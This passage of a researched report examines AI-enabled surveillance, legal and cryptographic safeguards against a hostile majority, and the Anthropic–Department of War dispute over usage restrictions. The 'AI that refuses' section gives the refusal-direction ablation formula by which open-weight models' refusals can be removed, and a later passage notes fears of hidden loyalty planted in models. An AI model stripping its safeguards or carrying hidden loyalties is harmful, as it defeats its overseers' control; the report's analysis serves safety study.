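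| Face-recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for wanted people in the street |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Flagged possible welfare fraud in Amsterdam |
| Lavender | Israel | Identified suspected militants in Gaza |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Selects people in Xinjiang for investigation |
| Sfera | Russia | Recognises faces in Moscow's metro |

The researchers followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state. They coded features that served any of six authoritarian traits: stronger coercion, weaker accountability, symbolic safeguards, control of information, preemptive repression, and the exclusion of particular groups. A safeguard is "symbolic" if it exists but nobody meaningfully enforces it.

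Lavender, the Israeli military's targeting software, is the starkest example of cursory human review. The military said that analysts checked whether each target met the legal criteria. Investigative reports found that they spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that he was male. That check cannot catch a man flagged by mistake, and the system reportedly had a 10% error rate. The vague reasons that police officers entered for searches of Flock's license plate data are a milder example.

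The analyst Tim Bernard notes in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (2026) that symbolic safeguards appeared mainly in the American and Israeli systems, while information control and preemptive repression appeared in the Chinese and Russian ones. A government that answers to courts and voters has more reason to display a safeguard. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data, by contrast, exempts police and intelligence work.

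Amsterdam formally dismantled SlimmeCheck, the only one of the six systems to end that way. The city had tested it before full use, and officials could cite results showing it did worse than the existing process. Sania and her co-authors therefore recommend setting performance thresholds before a trial begins, so that officials can abandon a failed system without losing face. They also want safeguards built into the software, because users ignore procedures.

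The study covered only features that help authoritarian rule and left those that restrain it for later work, so it can show that a safeguard failed but not how often safeguards succeed. Flock's search logs, for example, still have value because they exposed abuses they had failed to prevent. A log is useful if someone outside the police can read it and someone else can act on what it contains.

### Export controls

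Export controls can raise the price of mass surveillance in countries that cannot make the equipment. Since 2021, EU rules have let authorities require a licence to export surveillance technology that a buyer may use for repression, even if the product is not on a control list. In 2019, the United States restricted exports to 28 Chinese organisations over abuses in Xinjiang, including the camera maker Hikvision and the face-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii.

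Export controls can hurt a supplier. German prosecutors investigated the spyware company FinFisher over unlicensed exports to Turkey, and it became insolvent in 2022. But export controls do much less to stop a determined buyer. African governments, for example, buy mostly from Chinese suppliers, which are not subject to European licensing. The controls also do not restrict what a government with its own technology industry does at home.

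Export controls on surveillance technology are unusual among these safeguards because the buying country's parliament cannot repeal them. However, the exporting government can drop them whenever it decides that the trade or the alliance matters more.

### Banning a use or regulating it

Some campaigners think limits with exceptions are not enough. AlgorithmWatch's *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now* demands a complete ban on face recognition in public places, and cites Hungary as proof that governments can use the technology against whole groups. A complete ban is easier to enforce because any face recognition van in the street breaks it. Under the AI Act, a passer-by who sees one cannot tell whether a judge approved its use or whom the police are looking for.

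The police reply that a ban would let dangerous people go free. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 its live facial recognition cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces and led to 962 arrests, with only ten false alerts. Officers check each match before they act, and the system immediately deletes the biometric data of people who are not on the watchlist. Governments add that a search for an abducted child is hard to oppose, and that courts can enforce limits on when police may use the tool.

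The figures are a serious argument that the tool is useful against ordinary crime, though eight of the ten false alerts reportedly concerned Black people. But accuracy is also part of the danger in a police state, because a camera can identify a protest organiser as reliably as a robber once someone adds her picture to the list.

Hungary's example only partly supports AlgorithmWatch's argument, because a parliament that can widen an exception overnight could repeal a ban just as quickly. The more important difference is in what police already have when the law changes. Under regulation, they have cameras, a database and trained operators, while after years of a complete ban they would first have to buy equipment and train people. But a ban that police and voters consider dangerous may not last years, as happened in Virginia and New Orleans. A strict rule with a few popular exceptions could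 last longer, and would then protect people better than a ban that is repealed during the first crime wave.

### How a majority could remove the safeguards

In a hypothetical EU country with every safeguard described here, a party wins 52% of the seats in parliament and wants to watch its opponents. The next election is four years away. The party cannot change the constitution, because that takes two-thirds of the votes.

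| Safeguard | What the government does | Who could stop it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before purchase | Repeals it | Usually nobody | Days or weeks |
| Expiry date | Votes to extend the law | Usually nobody | Days or weeks |
| Ban on buying data | Repeals it | Usually nobody | Days or weeks |
| Independent inspector | Dismisses them or abolishes the office | Courts, often too late | A day to a few months |
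| Warrants protected by the constitution | Takes control of the constitutional court, then weakens the rule | The existing judges | One to two years |
| AI Act | Evades it by claiming national security | European Commission and EU court | Weeks to evade |
| European Court of Human Rights | Ignores its rulings, or leaves | Nobody can force it to stay | Six months' notice to leave |
| Foreign export controls | Buys from another country | Governments of the suppliers | Months |

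Our imaginary government could remove the safeguards that depend on ordinary laws in its first month, as Hungary removed its limits in 2025. Gaining control of the constitutional court takes longer. Poland's Law and Justice party won 51% of the seats in October 2015, and by December 2016 its preferred candidate was president of the Constitutional Tribunal. A friendly head of state had signed the party's laws and sworn in its judges. Our imaginary government might fail at this step if it lacked such an ally or if a coalition partner objected.

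An EU member state's government cannot repeal the AI Act alone. The Commission would have to propose the change, and the European Parliament and a large majority of national governments would have to agree. The 2026 amendments took almost eight months from proposal to signature, even with broad support. A proposal to legalise political surveillance would probably fail, so the government would break or evade the Act and wait for a lawsuit.

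Challenges in European courts can take years. Hungary passed the "child protection" law behind its Pride ban in June 2021, and the adviser to the EU's highest court did not give an opinion against it until June 2025. Poland widened police access to communications data in January 2016, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled against that law in May 2024. Financial pressure can work faster, but it has limits. The EU withheld billions of euros from both countries over the rule of law, yet this did not make either government fully restore independent courts before losing an election.

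So the imaginary government could remove nearly all the domestic safeguards in two years, and would probably face an election before the foreign courts finished hearing the cases against it. The safeguards would still have helped if voters had learned of the danger in time from the fights over them, or if they had kept the state from acquiring many surveillance tools it could abuse. Parliament can legalise live face recognition in a day, but a police force without cameras, software or trained operators would need many months to use it on a whole city.

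## Technical limits built into surveillance and AI systems

Engineers can design a surveillance system so that legal permission is not enough to abuse it. An abuser may also need a key that someone else holds, or recordings that the system never made or has already destroyed, which no vote in parliament can bring back.

### Collecting less and deleting sooner

In 2020 many countries introduced phone apps to warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. In the design by Apple and Google, phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth, and each phone did its own check for codes it had received from an infected person's phone. No authority received a list of who had met whom, so the police could not demand one. Singapore's TraceTogether app also kept its records on the phone, but the health ministry could link the codes to people. Ministers had said the data was only for contact tracing,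 but in January 2021 the government disclosed that police could order people to hand it over for criminal investigations and had already used it in a murder case.

If a system has to collect data, automatic deletion limits what the next government inherits. A city whose plate readers record 200,000 cars a day holds six million records under a 30-day limit and 1.4 million under a seven-day one. A new government can lengthen the limit, but it would then need about a year to build up a full year of records on people's movements.

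Ordinary deletion can miss backups and copies in other offices. One remedy is to encrypt each day's records with a separate key, store that key only in a single tamper-resistant device, and destroy the key on schedule. Every encrypted copy of that day's records then becomes unreadable, but any records that someone decrypted and saved beforehand remain readable.

### End-to-end encryption

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles a message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, so the company that carries the message cannot read it. The two phones first have to agree on a secret key, even though someone may be recording everything they send.

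For example, Anna's and Ben's phones both use the public numbers 5 and 23. Anna's phone picks the secret number 6, works out 5⁶ and sends the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 8. Ben's phone picks the secret number 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. Anna's phone then raises 19 to the power of 6, Ben's raises 8 to the power of 15, and both get a remainder of 2, which is their shared key. A listener has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19 but neither secret. With numbers this small, the listener could try every possibility, but phones use numbers so large that no existing computer could.

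When American prosecutors demanded a user's records from the messaging service Signal in 2016, Signal could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected. Many other services still record who contacts whom. Police can also read everything on a phone they have unlocked, and software that scans messages before they are encrypted, as some European proposals required, would bypass the encryption.

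Governments can order companies to change the design of their products. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new users in Britain its strongest encryption for cloud backups, after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access. Russia went further by blocking Signal in 2024 and requiring new phones to come with Max, a state-backed messenger, from September 2025. People in both countries could at least see these changes.

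Encryption raises the cost of mass surveillance far more than the cost of watching a few people. The New York Times reported in 2016 that the Israeli company NSO Group charged governments $650,000 to hack ten phones, plus a set-up fee. At that rate, hacking the phones of 1,000 dissidents would cost $65 million, which many governments could afford. Hacking a million phones would cost $65 billion. If the messages were unencrypted, a language model could read a million people's messages for about $320 a day. AI that finds software flaws could narrow this gap by making hacking much cheaper.

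### A key that three of five bodies must use together

Police have good reasons to keep some footage, for example as evidence of a murder. A city could encrypt it and divide the key among five bodies, so that any three together can open a file but any two learn nothing. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published this way of dividing a key in 1979. It works because it takes at least three points to determine a parabola.

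Suppose the key is 42. The city's computer picks two random numbers, say 5 and 3, and forms the curve

f(*x*) = 42 + 5*x* + 3*x*²

The computer keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by 101. The supreme court receives f(1) = 50, the data protection authority f(2) = 64, the parliamentary opposition f(3) = 84, the bar association f(4) = 9 and the ombudsman f(5) = 41. The computer then erases the curve. The first three bodies can recover the key by calculating 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42, and any other three can do so with different multipliers. If only the court and the data protection authority cooperate, they lack a third number. Each of its 101 possible values would give a different key, so they know no more about the key than before.

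A real key is far longer, and each body would use its share to do part of the work of decrypting one approved file. The bodies would not combine their shares, because anyone who saw the whole key could open everything.

Requiring all five parts of the key would make abuse harder, but losing any one part would make the key unusable. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to repeat its leadership election because one of three trustees had lost his part of the key and the system needed all three.

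The protection depends on the five bodies being independent. The table assumes that an independent body wrongly approves an abusive request 10% of the time and a government-controlled body always approves it.

| Bodies the government controls | Chance that an abusive request succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| One | 5% |
| Two | 27% |
| Three or more | 100% |

If one government appoints all five, the mathematics still works but protects nobody, because that government in effect makes all five decisions. Appointing three is enough. With five-year terms and one vacancy a year, a government would not appoint its third until its third year, when an election might be near.

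The government could pass a law dismissing the five bodies, but it would still need three of the old shares to open the archive, which it might get by threatening the holders. If any three holders destroyed their shares first, the footage would stay locked, including evidence in murder cases. The city could instead give three shares to bodies abroad, although few governments would let foreigners veto their criminal investigations. None of this protects new footage, which the government can encrypt with its own key.

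### Logs and searches

Audit logs are useful only if the police cannot quietly edit them. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same one. In a tamper-evident log, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

*h*ₙ = H(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

A search log can give each entry a cryptographic fingerprint that depends on all the entries before it. If an officer alters Tuesday's entry, every later fingerprint changes, so a court or newspaper that saved Friday's fingerprint can detect the alteration. If the fingerprints are arranged in a tree, a system needs only about 24 of them to prove that one search appears in a log of 12 million, the size of the Flock logs the EFF obtained.

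Such a log preserves whatever reason is entered, even if it is vague or false. It also doesn't record searches done elsewhere. The holders of a split key could prevent some of those searches by refusing to decrypt a file until the request appears in the log.

Engineers can also limit what a search reveals. To catch a pair of bank robbers in 2010, the FBI obtained more than 150,000 phone numbers that had connected to towers near the robberies, and looked for one that appeared at several of them. In 2014 the computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum showed how agencies could find such a number without seeing the others.

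In a simple version of the method, two phone companies each hold a list of phone numbers, and software turns every number into a value *x*. The first company raises its values to a secret power *a*, the second raises its values to a secret power *b*, and they exchange the results. Each company then raises the values it received to its own secret power. A phone number on both lists becomes *x*ᵃᵇ on both, because the order of the powers doesn't matter. The other values look random, so investigators learn only the numbers that appear on both lists.

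But the software has no way to check whether the search is justified. It would find a phone that had been near three protests as easily as one that had been near three robbed banks. Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it announced a similar system to match users' photos against known images of child abuse. Critics pointed out that a government could demand that Apple add other images to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year. A judge could approve each list and cap its length, but the design would then depend on the judge again.

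### How little research serves these limits

In 2025, Barez, Friend and colleagues, a group led from the University of Oxford, examined how much AI research might help people resist authoritarian uses of AI. For their paper *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, they searched the papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, for keywords in four areas.

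| Area | What it can do | What a police state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, including differential privacy | Let an agency learn totals without learning about individuals | Refuse to use it, because it wants names |
| Federated learning and its security | Train a model on people's own devices without collecting their raw data | Use the finished model to pick out dissidents |
| Interpretability | Show why a system flagged someone | Ignore the explanation |
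| Tools for citizens | Hide a face or disguise internet traffic | Ban the tool or improve the software |

Differential privacy is the least familiar of these. Suppose an agency asks a million people whether they attended a protest. Each person secretly tosses a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads or no for tails. If 30% of people say yes, about 25 percentage points come from the second toss. The other 5 come from the half who told the truth, so about 10% of people attended. This estimate is accurate to within about 0.2 points, but only a quarter of those who said yes were at the protest. A method is differentially private if adding or changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any result by at most *e*^ε, which is 3 in this example. A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accurate results.

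Barez and colleagues conclude that mainstream research gives such safeguards limited attention. Consistent with this, *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) found 1,322 papers on AI privacy at leading machine-learning, language and security conferences over the decade from 2016. By comparison, NeurIPS alone accepted more than 4,000 papers on all subjects in 2024.

Keyword counts are a rough measure, however. The Oxford list has only five terms for citizens' tools, and it includes "attention head" and "responsible AI", which appear in many papers unrelated to surveillance. The count also leaves out cryptography conferences, where researchers publish much of the work on encryption and private search. A government could also use interpretability research to check whether its own AI was loyal.

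Barez and colleagues identify four gaps. Little evidence shows which safeguards governments use, some safeguards do not yet work on large models, public agencies almost never switch them on by default, and authoritarian governments already have more data and money than the people resisting them. The group proposes three lines of research:

- privacy methods that work on models with billions of parameters and cost less than 3% in accuracy, along with logs that carry a mathematical proof for every decision
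- explanations with guarantees, for example that ethnicity changed a score by no more than a set amount
- tools for citizens, such as phone software that scrambles faces in real time

Barez and colleagues also want conferences to reserve space for this work and funders to pay for it. They answer critics who call an arms race with the state futile by arguing that cheap tools such as the encryption program PGP and the anonymity network Tor have shifted power towards citizens before. This argument is more convincing for encryption than for hiding faces, because a protester cannot change a photograph that police saved last year, and newer software may recognise her in it. The group accepts that determined authorities can seize data at its source, outlaw the tools or ignore the evidence.

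### AI that refuses

Developers can also train the AI itself to refuse to help with unlawful surveillance, by rewarding refusals in many example conversations. That matters most while the model runs on the developer's computers. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can undo the training. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single direction in the vectors the models compute internally. If *r* is a vector of length 1 in that direction, replacing each internal vector *x* with

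*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*

removes it, and the models then answered most of the harmful requests they had previously refused.

A model may also fail to detect what it is being used for. A request to summarise one message looks harmless, even if software is sending the same request for messages from a million people.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and refuse illegal orders even from the people they serve. A police robot built this way would restore some of the resistance that disappears when a ruler replaces soldiers with machines. But it would have to interpret disputed laws, and it would enforce repressive laws passed by parliament. It would have refused to help enforce Hungary's ban on Pride marches only if it gave priority to constitutional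 or European law.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The most serious test of a company's refusal to allow surveillance involved uses that may well have been legal. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

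Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, explained why a promise to obey the law was not enough. He argued that buying Americans' data without a warrant and using AI to assemble it into a picture of anyone's life was legal only because the law had not caught up. AI that only followed the law might therefore have carried out surveillance that Anthropic refused to allow.

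On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

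Two courts then reached opposite results under different statutes. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier. In September a court of appeals in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation, which let the Pentagon continue removing Claude. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to do so. Neither ruling settled whether the surveillance would be legal.

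The limits in dispute existed only in a contract. The California court found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. The company might therefore never have known if officials had broken the terms.

Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said that the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and that the models would run in the cloud with its own safety software. After criticism, it announced an amendment that barred intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. As written, these terms came close to what Anthropic had wanted. Running the model in the cloud could also give a supplier more ways to enforce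 its terms, though outsiders cannot check how either side interprets them.

### Whether companies should have this power

The government objected that a private company should not decide how an elected government uses its tools. In a post quoted by Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said that military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

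The majority of the judges in Washington shared part of this worry. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the department considered necessary. The California court had found no means of changing a deployed model. But the developer trains each new model before delivering it, and the department's tests might miss the kind of hidden loyalty that Davidson and his co-authors fear.

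The objection is much stronger against hidden or technical control than against a published contract term. Voters can read a published term, and a department that dislikes it can buy from another company. A company that could secretly switch off an army's software would hold a power that voters never gave it, even if it used that power only to stop surveillance.

A company's refusal also does little to stop a government that can buy from another company. If five companies could do the work and each had a 70% chance of refusing, all five would refuse only 17% of the time. Punishing the first company to refuse would lower that chance further. A government can use an open-weight model to read messages, so refusal matters mainly for tasks that only the most advanced models can do.

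### When the government is determined

The hypothetical government with 52% of the seats could try to weaken or remove the technical limits as well as the legal ones. The table is based on the assumption that engineers had installed the technical limits before that government took office.

| Limit | How the government gets round it | What it still lacks | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion after seven days | Orders longer storage | Everything already deleted | The staff who change the setting |
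| End-to-end encryption | Orders a weaker design or blocks the app | Old messages, except on phones it seizes or hacks | Every user of a blocked app |
| Split key | Captures three holders, or uses a new key | The old archive, until three holders give in | The five bodies |
| Tamper-evident log | Searches outside the system | A way to rewrite past entries unnoticed | Auditors, if entries suddenly stop |
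| Search that reveals only matches | Puts its opponents on the list | The other records | Whoever approves the list |
| AI that refuses | Switches to an open model or trains its own | The best models, perhaps | The company it leaves |

Most of these limits delay the government. Deletion could make it wait a year for a useful record of people's movements, and staggered appointments could keep it from opening an old archive for more than two years. Encryption mainly makes surveillance more expensive, which forces the government to choose whom to hack. People can also be warned by an attempt to remove a limit, as they were in Britain, provided that someone is still allowed to publish the news. If the government secretly gives the order to a single supplier, people might not find out.

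An established police state can avoid most of these obstacles by leaving them out of the systems it designs. Its citizens then have only the tools they can install themselves, such as encrypted messengers, and they may be arrested just for having one on their phones.
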